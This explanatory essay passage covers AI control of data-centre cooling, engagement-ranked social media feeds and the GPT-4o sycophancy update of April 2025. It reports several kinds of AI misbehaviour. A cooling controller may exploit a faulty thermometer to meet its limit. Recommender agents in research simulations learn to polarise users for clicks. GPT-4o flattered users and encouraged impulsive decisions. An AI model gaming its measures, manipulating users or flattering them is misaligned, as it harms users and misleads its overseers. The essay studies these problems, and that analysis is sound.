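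In a live test, the system cut cooling energy by 40% and PUE overhead, the part of PUE above 1, by 15%. The percentage saving in the building's total electricity is smaller. For example, if the servers draw 1,000 kW and everything else draws 120 kW, PUE is 1.12. Cutting the 120 kW by 15% saves 18 kW, or 1.6% of the total.

Operators vetted the recommendations and changed the settings themselves. They learned from the software, for example, that spreading the cooling load over more machines could save energy. But they told DeepMind that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, and asked whether the software could do it. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that by August 2018 a new system was setting the equipment directly in several data centres. It made a decision every five minutes, or 288 times a day, so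 nobody could have reviewed each one properly. Operators no longer approved individual changes, but they could still set limits and override the system.

Gamble and Gao report that energy use per unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level when direct control began and about 30% below it nine months later. They attribute the improvement to the growing amount of training data. However, a comparison with the past cannot separate the software's effect from that of changes in weather, equipment or server load.

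### How the software picks a setting

Gamble and Gao describe the control loop only in outline. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, give the details of a system with a similar core algorithm, which DeepMind and Google later tried in two other buildings. Every five minutes, it works as follows:

1. The software reads the sensors.
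2. It generates up to 100,000 candidate combinations of settings, leaving out any that break a fixed limit on the settings themselves.
3. Ten neural networks predict the energy use and the resulting temperatures, flows and other limited quantities for each candidate. The spread between their predictions serves as a measure of uncertainty.
4. The software removes a candidate if, for any limited quantity, prediction + spread > limit.
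5. From the rest, it usually picks the candidate with the lowest value of predicted energy + spread.
6. The local control system checks the chosen settings, and can change them, before the equipment moves.

In the following invented example, the cooling water may be no warmer than 45°F.

| Candidate | Predicted power (kW) | Predicted peak temperature (°F) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 ± 10 | 44.0 ± 0.5 | allowed, score 310 |
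| B | 280 ± 10 | 44.8 ± 0.5 | removed, because 45.3 is above the limit |
| C | 285 ± 40 | 43.5 ± 0.5 | allowed, score 325 |

The software picks A, although B and C should use less power, because B is too close to the limit and the networks' predictions for C differ too much. But a system that always avoided uncertain settings would never learn their effects. In 5% of its decisions, about 14 a day, Luo and colleagues' system therefore counted uncertainty in a candidate's favour, which would make C more likely to be chosen than A. B would still be excluded, because the limits also apply to experiments.

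There is some dispute about whether Google's own system counts as reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it, for lack of a public primary source showing that it was not predictive control. In a separate project on server-floor cooling, Google did use model predictive control, as some insulin pumps do. Lu, Ryu and colleagues (2018) nevertheless describe that project as reinforcement learning in *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control*. The best public evidence for calling Google's own system reinforcement learning is Luo and colleagues' statement that their core algorithm resembles the data-centre one. The distinction makes little difference to the people in charge, since both methods choose among predicted outcomes and depend on limits that people wrote.

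### The safeguards and their purposes

Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards in the data-centre system:

- Uncertainty estimates rule out actions whose effects the networks cannot predict with confidence.
- Two layers of checking compare each action with the operators' list of limits in the cloud, and then with a separate list at the plant. A faulty instruction has to pass both lists before it can reach the equipment.
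- Continuous monitoring detects violations that happen despite the predictions.
- Automatic failover puts the plant into a neutral state after a violation, without waiting for a person.
- Smooth transfer prevents the handover itself from causing a sudden change.
- Constant communication between the cloud and the plant presumably keeps the equipment from following an old instruction after a lost connection.
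- The ordinary rules remain available as a backup, so leaving AI control does not mean running the plant by hand.
- Human override takes precedence over any AI action, and operators can leave AI control at any time.

Google also confined the system to a narrower operating range than it might have used. This reduced the savings, but Gamble and Gao planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

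### The trial in two commercial buildings

Luo and colleagues tested their system, BCOOLER, with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building-management systems, on a university's chiller plant and in a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The objective was to minimise the chiller plant's energy use. BCOOLER controlled 12 settings, including the chillers' water temperatures, the pump flow and the number of pumps and cooling towers in use. A hand-written rule set the number of chillers running, because a chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

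The system had 59 constraints on its settings and 24 on what the sensors would measure afterwards. BCOOLER could guarantee that it met the setting constraints by never proposing a forbidden setting. It could only predict whether it would meet the sensor constraints, and the building managers tolerated small violations of these. Luo and colleagues considered turning the sensor constraints into penalties but found it very hard to get anyone to say how large the penalties should be.

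That choice can matter more than the learning algorithm. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) compared a strict comfort limit with a weighted penalty for discomfort in a simulated house with a heat pump. At the largest weight on the paper's scale, energy use differed by at most 2% between three algorithms, but by 7–33% between the limit and the penalty. The stricter versions used more energy and kept the house more comfortable.

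To measure the savings, Luo and colleagues alternated each day between BCOOLER and Trane's existing rules for three months at each site. They discarded the first two hours after every switch, then compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the commercial complex. It met the sensor constraints about as often as the existing rules did.

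This design is much stronger than a comparison with previous years. The engineers had also tuned the existing rules before the trial, so the savings compared with an average plant might be larger. But BCOOLER saved less in hot weather and under heavy load, when the machines were near full capacity and it had few choices, so results from a mild season could overstate a full year's savings. The team was also fixing and improving the software during the trial, which makes it hard to say how much of the rise in savings over time came from learning.

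### Sensors, data and unwritten rules

Some sensors stuck at one value, jumped suddenly or gave readings that were physically impossible. Others drifted out of calibration. At one site the thermometer inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, where the 45°F limit applied. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main pipe's reading to exactly 45°F and saved energy.

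Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement, which is correct if the main thermometer was accurate. If the chiller's thermometer was accurate instead, the water was at 47°F and BCOOLER was exploiting a faulty sensor, much as the heating policy in the first section exploited the lamp. The software would learn the same behaviour in both cases because its constraint applies to a thermometer reading rather than the water's actual temperature. Only a check with a third thermometer could show which of the two was accurate.

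The training data was also a problem. Nearly a year of records came from the existing rules, which had used the same settings so often that the networks learned to ignore the settings and predict energy use from the weather and load alone. Their predictions looked accurate but were useless for choosing an action. The team found this by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the prediction moved as engineers expected. For example, at a low load, running two chillers should use more energy than running one. Choosing the networks' inputs more carefully helped, as did training only on BCOOLER's own data, although the existing rules had supplied about ten times as much. A single plant adds only about 300 examples a day, but the managers expected the system to match the existing rules within weeks.

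The managers' knowledge was also hard to write down. They could judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every unacceptable one in advance. One temperature limit became a nested formula with six other quantities in it, some of which the managers could change. Sometimes conflicting constraints ruled out every candidate action, and BCOOLER returned control to the existing rules. The team also noticed that the existing rules sometimes produced actions that BCOOLER's constraints forbade, so Trane and the researchers relaxed those constraints.

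### Harms that no constraint covers

Both discoveries concerned constraints that were too tight. A missing constraint is harder to notice, because the software keeps finding allowed settings and the energy bill falls. For instance, if nobody has set a limit on how often a valve may move, the system could wear out the valve while meeting every constraint.

The designers' safeguards help only partly. A second list of limits catches an omission from the first only if its author thought of something different. Uncertainty estimates exclude unfamiliar actions, but they cover only the quantities that the networks predict. Ten networks can make the same predictions about energy and temperature while none predicts wear. The narrow operating range is probably the most useful protection, since it keeps the plant near conditions whose effects engineers already know, including effects on things that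 nobody measures.

It also removes some of the reason for using the software. Dan Fuenffinger, a Google operator whom Gamble and Gao quote, found it "amazing" that the system learned to use winter weather to make colder water than normal. Unusual settings like this can let a learned controller outperform the old rules, but they are also where an unlisted harm is most likely. Engineers can find such settings by comparing the software's choices with the old rules, as Luo and colleagues regularly did, but somebody still has to judge whether each one is a good idea.

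### Whether operators keep their skill

That judgement depends on experience, and operators get less of it when software makes every decision, even if the law requires a person to be in charge. With the 2016 system, operators had to read each recommendation and carry it out, and they learned from doing so. When software controls the plant directly, they may go months without adjusting it, then have to take over during an emergency or on the hottest day of the year.

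Gamble and Gao answer that operators are always in control, can leave AI mode whenever they like, and have the ordinary rules to fall back on. This fallback makes the problem less serious than it would be in an aircraft, because nobody has to run the pumps by hand. But someone must first notice when the software is performing badly while still meeting its constraints. And if nobody retunes the ordinary rules during two years of new pumps and servers, they may suit the plant as poorly as the old gain suited the half-broken heater.

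Adaptation can also hide the need for maintenance. BCOOLER retrained every day, so it could adjust to a chiller that was slowly clogging with mineral scale, much as the X-15's controller masked electronic failures.

Neither Gamble and Gao nor Luo and colleagues report how well operators ran the plant after a long period of AI control, so loss of skill is a plausible risk, but there is no direct evidence of it in this case. In Luo and colleagues' trial, the old rules ran the plant every other day, so they stayed in working order and the staff kept seeing how the plant behaved under them. As a similar precaution, a permanent system could return to ordinary control for one day a month. This would give up about a thirtieth of the savings and would also show whether the AI was still producing them.

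### Later deployments and what they save

In 2024, Zhan and colleagues tested a learned controller in a commercial data centre in China that hosts a large video-sharing site. The controller set the fans and water valves of the air-cooling units in two server rooms. The operator let it control four units at first, then six, then all ten or eleven in each room. The remaining units stayed under conventional control in case something went wrong. The operator could therefore approve each expansion, but not each of the decisions the controller made every five minutes.

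The controller's temperature limit was a penalty in its reward rather than a constraint. The penalty for each sensor was proportional to

ln(1 + e^(T − limit))

where T is the temperature in °C. The expression is about 0.007 at five degrees below the limit, 0.7 at the limit and 5 at five degrees above it. In more than 2,000 hours the controller never broke the 25°C limit for the air supplied to the servers. On a small test installation with a stricter limit, two rival learning methods did save energy by letting that air get too warm.

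Zhan and colleagues report savings of 14–21%, but only in the energy used by the air-cooling units. In one room, these units' energy use fell from about 4.4% of the servers' to 3.4%, a saving of about 1% of the servers' electricity. The highest figures come from comparing spring days under the old controller with autumn days under the new one. On neighbouring days in May, when the new controller ran four units, the saving was 14–18%.

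The controller tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly wider, which could have shifted some energy use to the chillers. Zhan and colleagues checked for this and found that the water temperature and pump speed stayed stable, though they did not measure the chillers' energy use in that check. In *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, Khabbazi and Kircher (2026) show how much ignoring such a shift can inflate savings. In their simulation, a controller heated one quarter of a building and appeared to save $1.83 over five days by letting that quarter get cooler. Heat then flowed in from the other rooms and raised their heating cost by $1.21, so the whole building saved only $0.62.

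Since 2021, Meta has used reinforcement learning to set the airflow in some of its data centres, training the controller in a simulator first. *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) gives Meta's own figures for one pilot region, a 20% cut in the energy used by supply fans and a 4% cut in water use.

Independent reviewers are cautious about claims like these. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to savings at other sites, and notes that Google's 40% from 2016 is still the industry's best-known benchmark. *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 104 papers on field tests in homes and commercial buildings and judges that 71% used methods that could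 make the savings unreliable. Some tests compared the real building with a simulated one, and others lasted only a few days or covered a few rooms. In the more reliable tests, commercial buildings saved an average of 15% of their heating and cooling energy, close to what Luo and colleagues found. Only 13 of the papers discussed the cost or difficulty of installing and maintaining the controllers, and one commercial installation took 239 person-days.

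Even a reliable saving may not reduce emissions, which was one of the purposes Google gave for the work in 2016 and 2018. PUE and energy per unit of cooling are ratios, so a company can improve both while using far more electricity. If PUE falls from 1.12 to 1.10 while the servers' load grows by half, the building uses 47% more electricity. Google's data centres have kept getting more efficient, but Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that the company's electricity use, water use and greenhouse gas emissions reached record levels in 2025 because its AI infrastructure was growing faster than its efficiency.

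## Social media feeds that learn from engagement

A social media feed selects and orders the posts or videos each user sees. Most large platforms rank posts by predicted engagement, such as whether the user will click, reply or watch to the end, and put the posts with the highest predictions first. Unlike the data-centre software in the previous section, which could measure the energy it was meant to save, a platform cannot directly measure whether a post was worth someone's time, so it uses engagement as a proxy. Engagement also brings in advertising money, so it measures the company's goal more directly than the user's.

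### How one weight can reorder a feed

For each candidate post, a model trained on past behaviour predicts the probability of each kind of engagement. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and shows the posts with the highest totals first. It then records what the user does and retrains the model on the new records. Ranking is the inner loop and retraining is the adaptation loop. People choose the weights, which define the objective.

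In this invented example, a like is worth 1 point.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply is worth 2 | Score if a reply is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Angry post about an election | 5% | 6% | 0.17 | 0.35 |

The feed ranks the photo first if a reply is worth less than 3 points and the angry post first if a reply is worth more, even though the posts and the user are the same.

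Real ranking formulas have more terms. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). The weights Twitter published with its source code that spring made a predicted reply worth 27 predicted likes, so the angry post would easily have ranked higher.

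Once the angry post is at the top, more people see it and reply, so the data for the next retraining contains more posts like it and fewer holiday photos. Writers also notice which posts attract readers. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which the combination of rewarding engagement and personalising the ranking increased polarisation and the reading of ideologically extreme material.

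### When the system can change its users

A social media feed learns from its users' behaviour, and it can also change what they enjoy, believe and expect. A heater can change the temperature of a room but not the temperature its occupants find comfortable.

Suppose a user clicks on 30% of cooking posts and 20% of political posts, and the feed will make ten recommendations. Ten cooking posts would earn three clicks on average. If seeing four political posts raised the user's click rate on politics to 50%, ten political posts would earn 3.8 clicks on average, from four posts at 20% and six at 50%. A myopic system, which considers only the next click, always picks cooking. A system that also counts later clicks picks politics whenever the expected number of recommendations is more than six. A click earns the same reward whether the system found out what the user liked or changed it.

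*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gave the name "auto-induced distributional shift" to a change in a system's input data that the system itself causes. A news feed can cause this shift by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict, or by changing the interests of those who stay. The shift can also be desirable, as when a good collision alarm changes its own data by preventing collisions.

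Krueger and colleagues studied when a learning system would exploit such a shift. In one test, an agent repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lost it half a point immediately and gained it a full point at the next step. They set the agent to value only the current step, so it should always have defected, and with ordinary training it did. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many agents now cooperated, even though the reward was unchanged, because this selection favoured learners that had gained from their own earlier cooperation. Even without this selection, a common algorithm called Q-learning kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs.

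Platforms compare versions of their feeds and keep the ones that retain users best. This selection could favour a version that changes its users, even if every model inside it looks only at the next click. Making the ranking model myopic in this way looks like an easy safeguard, but it may not be enough.

Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this by repeatedly moving each learner to a different copy of the environment, so that another learner would benefit from its investment. This worked well in the simple tests but not in their simulated news feed. In that simulation, seeing a topic always increased a user's interest in it, and users whose interests matched the feed came back more often. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and both the users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. They add that the same problem can arise whenever a system is trained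 on human feedback, including chatbots that learn to please.

### Tampering with simulated users

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines user tampering as a recommender manipulating people's opinions to increase its long-term reward. Its formal test compares the policy the system learned with the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on what users later wanted. If the two ever recommend different things in the same situation, the system is exploiting user tampering.

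This differs from tampering with the code that computes the score, because the reward function stays intact while the user's clicks change. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most remedies for reward tampering therefore don't carry over. One remedy that might work is to reward the system according to a model of the user's original tastes, but the model would go out of date when the user took up a new interest for reasons unrelated to the feed.

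To show that a system could learn such a strategy, they trained a Q-learning agent to recommend 30 posts to each simulated user, choosing each post from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Following research in which exposure to opposing views hardened people's own, they made users more likely to click on their own side's posts after seeing posts from the other side, up to a 75% chance.

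With left-wing users, the agent spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out their politics. It then showed them mainly right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked on, and spent the second half showing them left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. This strategy could increase total clicks. Thirty left-wing posts would get an average of 12 clicks from a strong-left user whose click rate stayed the same. If provoking the user with right-wing posts raised that rate to the maximum by the halfway point, the last 15 posts alone would get about 11.

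The agent did not tamper with the centrist user, whom it could not polarise. A simple rule that recommended ten posts at random and then stuck with the most-clicked source earned similar totals, so giving up tampering would have lowered the agent's total only slightly in this simulation. The agent still learned to tamper every time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose a way to predict such changes before a platform releases a new recommender. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose, and use it to simulate how preferences would develop under the new system. They then score the users' choices by three sets of preferences: those the users have at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed under a random feed. Carroll and colleagues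 treat the random feed as a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

They tested this on simulated users who behaved more predictably if they held certain preferences, which gave the recommender a reason to push them there. These are the total scores:

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning on engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
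| Reinforcement learning on all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning on engagement produced the most satisfied users as measured by the preferences it had led them to adopt, but their choices had no value as measured by their initial preferences. Training on all three scores prevented most of this and reduced engagement by about 30%. The myopic recommender also shifted users away from their initial preferences, but less.

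The comparison with a random feed is debatable. Someone who discovers opera through a good recommendation has also changed in a way that a random feed might never have caused, and the method would count that change against the recommender. Carroll and colleagues accept this limitation and propose the scores as a way to flag changes for investigation. They do not claim that every flagged change is bad.

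In all three studies, the researchers wrote the rule for how recommendations change the simulated users. The simulations show that learning systems can find and exploit such a rule if one exists, but not that real users follow it. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice. Field studies can show that a real feed changes its users, but not that it learned to do so because the change increases engagement. Kasirzadeh and Evans's test would require retraining the feed as though its users never changed, which only the platform could do.

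### What engagement ranking selects

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated all the tweets in random order without being told which list each came from.

The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the tweets normally vary). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, both by 0.24, and left readers feeling worse about that side, by 0.17. The comparison controls for whom people chose to follow, which earlier studies of angry posts often didn't. But it covers only the top of the feed at one moment and can't show whether the feelings lasted. The volunteers were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users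 overall.

Milli and colleagues also asked whether people wanted to see tweets like these. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection, by 0.18 standard deviations.

### Does engagement reveal what people want?

Platforms can argue that behaviour is better evidence of what people want than surveys are. People may say they want serious news because it sounds respectable, then spend the evening reading celebrity gossip, and a platform that relied on their survey answers would bore them. In Twitter's internal tests, people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. Milli and colleagues also cite research on YouTube in which many viewers of extreme channels had sought them out, arriving through subscriptions and outside links.

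The argument is weaker when the behaviour is automatic. People slow down to look at a car crash without wishing for more crashes, and users in the Twitter audit seem to have engaged with political tweets in a similar way. Engagement is also poor evidence of what people want if the feed helped create that want, as the simulated users show.

A platform that ranked posts by what users say they want, instead of by what they click, would still be relying on an imperfect proxy. Milli and colleagues took the roughly 20 tweets each user had rated and selected the ten that the user most wanted to see. The new list was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A larger pool might have contained civil posts from opponents that users would have welcomed.

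### Experiments on real feeds

The largest early experiments took place during the 2020 US election. Academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, and showed others fewer reshared posts or fewer posts from like-minded sources. People who got the chronological feed used the platforms less, but none of the changes detectably affected polarisation or political attitudes.

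Later researchers changed feeds without the platforms' help by writing browser extensions that reorder posts before the user sees them. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this on X (formerly Twitter) with 1,256 users in the summer of 2024. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as support for partisan violence or hostility to the other party, and flagged any post that expressed at least four. After three days without changes, the extension spent a week moving flagged posts down some users' feeds and adding more of them to other users' feeds. Control groups kept their usual feeds.

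Users who saw fewer flagged posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and users who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both effects are small and imprecise (the first could be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees), but they point in opposite directions, as they should if the posts were the cause. Anger and sadness also changed while people were reading, but not in the survey afterwards. About three-quarters of users noticed no effect on their experience. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team had removed nothing from the feeds, partly because of concerns about censorship.

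*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election, with 9,386 users. Two promoted "bridging" posts, which show qualities such as curiosity or compassion, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted would interest both Republicans and Democrats. A fourth added posts that challenged political stereotypes, and a fifth added news from credible outlets.

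Taken together, the five rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees. They had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy with opponents or support for political violence. Users also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, so a feed that benefits society somewhat may not be the one users enjoy most. Time spent rose by about 20 seconds a day on X but fell by similar amounts on Facebook and Reddit. Stray and colleagues conclude that reducing polarisation need not conflict with a business built on engagement, which fits their results for X better than their results for Facebook and Reddit.

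The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people's phones still showed the ordinary feeds. If a platform adopted such a ranking, it would apply on phones too and might change what people post. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect in that case, but only a platform can test this.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) may explain the null results from 2020. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 US users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm used X more and moved towards conservative positions on current issues by 0.12 standard deviations. For instance, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. Party allegiance and hostility between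 the parties did not change. People who switched from the algorithm to the chronological feed showed no change in their political views.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and less than half as many from news organisations. People new to the algorithm began following conservative activists, whose posts would then still appear if they switched back to the chronological feed. An experiment that turns the algorithm off, as Meta's did, would not detect an effect that had already happened.

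The explanation is plausible but not certain. Only 24% of the users had been on the chronological feed, and because they had chosen it themselves, they may react differently from other people. The study also covered only X in 2023, so the direction of the effect may not generalize. Another platform's algorithm might promote other views or none, and X's own may have changed since.

### What users can change

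Switching to a chronological feed does not restore what the user saw before if they now follow many accounts that the algorithm recommended. Gauthier and colleagues could record feeds for only a small group, but within it the chronological feeds of people who had been moved to the algorithm contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had not been moved. In the terms used for the heater, a chronological feed is an override rather than a rollback. It stops the ranking, but to undo its effects the user would also have to go through the list of accounts they follow.

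Most platforms also have buttons for rejecting a post. *Does This Button Work?*, a 2022 Mozilla Foundation study, tested YouTube's controls with more than 20,000 volunteers. When a volunteer rejected a video, their browser sent YouTube one of its four kinds of negative feedback, or nothing if they were in the control group. Compared with the control group, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history 29%, "Dislike" 12%, and "Not interested" 11%. YouTube replied that it did not intend its controls to block whole topics.

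Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, ran a more controlled test on TikTok, which relies heavily on signals such as watch time. They built automated accounts that showed an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting over 200 videos, then copied each account's history to several new accounts. For the next 200 videos, some copies skipped everything, while others watched the videos on the topic and then marked them "Not interested".

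Both methods made the topic appear less often, and the button usually worked better than skipping. But the button is hard to find, because users have to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video. For a final 200 videos, some accounts stopped objecting and watched videos on the topic again, and it soon dominated many of their feeds. This happened less with sports betting than with cooking or fitness.

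A feed cannot tell a renewed interest from a lapse. Someone who watches cooking videos again may have become interested in cooking again, but for a person trying to give up betting, watching one more betting video is a lapse. The problem arises because pressing a button to see less of something gives the learning system evidence without constraining it. Twitter's published formula, for example, gave a weight of −74 to the chance that a user would react to a post by asking for less of it or by blocking or muting its author. A 1% chance of that reaction lowered a post's score by 0.74 points, which a 5.5% chance of a reply fully offset. A keyword filter, which TikTok also offers, is closer to a constraint, although it misses any video whose description omits the word.

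Language models now let people steer a feed by describing what they want. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a system by Kolluri and colleagues that lets people re-rank their feeds as they read, according to 78 values such as wisdom and usefulness. In early 2026, Meta's Threads began letting users write a post that starts with "Dear Algo" and says what they want to see more or less of. The request changes their feed for three days, so it too is an override.

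Written instructions can express things that clicks can't, such as "no betting, even if I watch it". Their effect still depends on how a model interprets the words and how much weight the platform gives them against predicted engagement. An audit like the one on TikTok could measure this effect by giving different instructions to accounts with the same history. Instructions would also have the bias that Milli and colleagues found in stated preferences, since many people would ask to see less of their political opponents.

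### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and places extra duties on those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. All but the smallest platforms must explain in their terms and conditions which main parameters determine their recommendations, why some count more than others, and how users can influence them. If a platform offers several ways of ranking, users must be able to switch between them easily from the feed. The Act does not require platforms to publish numerical weights, so a platform could give an accurate explanation without disclosing how many likes a reply is worth.

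The largest platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, meaning automated analysis of a person's data to predict things such as their interests or behaviour. Gauthier and colleagues' results suggest that this option may do little for people who switch to it after years on the ranked feed, if it shows them the accounts they already follow. The platforms must also assess, every year, the risks that their design creates for matters such as elections, mental health and children, and reduce those risks. Under the Act, they may have to change their recommender systems to do so. This duty may be more important than the others because it can extend to the recommender's objective, whereas the others mainly give users information and a way to opt out. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

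The Commission has been slow to enforce the Act against ranking systems. Its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned X's paid blue checkmarks, advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The Commission continued to investigate X's recommender system, and in January 2026 it extended the investigation to cover X's move to a recommender based on Grok, xAI's language model.

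A Dutch court acted sooner on the right to a feed without profiling. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, it ordered Meta to make that option easy to reach on Facebook and Instagram and to preserve the user's choice. The apps had been returning users to the profiled feed when reopened.

In February 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the Act. It cited endless scrolling, automatic playback, notifications and the highly personalised recommender, and suggested that TikTok might have to change the basic design of its service. After a preliminary finding, the company can reply or offer changes before the Commission decides whether to impose a fine.

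## AI assistants retrained on their users' reactions

AI assistants such as ChatGPT also learn from their users, though usually more slowly than a social media feed does. ChatGPT's users can rate a reply with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and OpenAI can train the next version on those ratings. A rating is more deliberate than a pause while scrolling, but people usually give it soon after reading the reply, before they can know whether the advice was good.

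### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In spring 2025, ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o, and 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. That April, an update made the model flatter its users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions, which AI researchers call sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when someone mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

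OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains such updates. Engineers first train the model on examples of good replies, then use reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's own replies. These signals measure whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users like it. OpenAI gives each signal a weight, as the designer of the heated room weighted warmth and energy.

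The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In this invented example, a user asks about putting their savings into a weak business idea, and the model could give one of two replies.

| Reply | Main signal | User ratings | Total if ratings count for 20% | Total if ratings count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

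The flattering reply gets the higher total score once ratings count for more than a third of the total, even though the main signal always scores the honest reply higher. OpenAI believes something similar happened in April. Its primary reward signal had been limiting sycophancy, and the changes in the update together weakened that signal's influence. These changes included fresher data and a different use of the model's memory of past conversations, and each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI did not publish how much weight each signal received, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the problem came from the ratings alone.

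### Why the tests passed

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which tested the model on prepared questions, covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, but none of the evaluations required for a release tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mainly checked for harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compared a small group of users given the new version with users of the old one on thumbs ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use. Since OpenAI had trained the update partly to earn good ratings, a test that counted ratings was likely to favour it, including its flattery.

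Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that the winning version, known internally as HH, also made users more likely to return each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and said it felt off. According to three employees, the team set up a channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI describes a vaguer warning. It says some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but some were more concerned about tone and style. It also says testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing.

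Both accounts agree that OpenAI released the update because the measurements looked good. There was a case for releasing it, since a company that let a few testers' taste overrule its users would also make mistakes. But these testers were the only check on the model's conversational behaviour that didn't depend on users' approval. OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision and promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the A/B results are good. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

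### Undoing the update

The release and rollback took less than a week:

- On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began releasing the update.
- On Friday it completed the release.
- Over the weekend it monitored early use and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving.
- Late on Sunday night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This reduced the flattery without changing the model itself.
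- On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The restored version, called GG internally, dated from late March. OpenAI described its replies as more balanced, but Sam Altman, its chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding. Going back further to remove more of the flattery would also have removed those gains, because a rollback restores everything about the earlier version.

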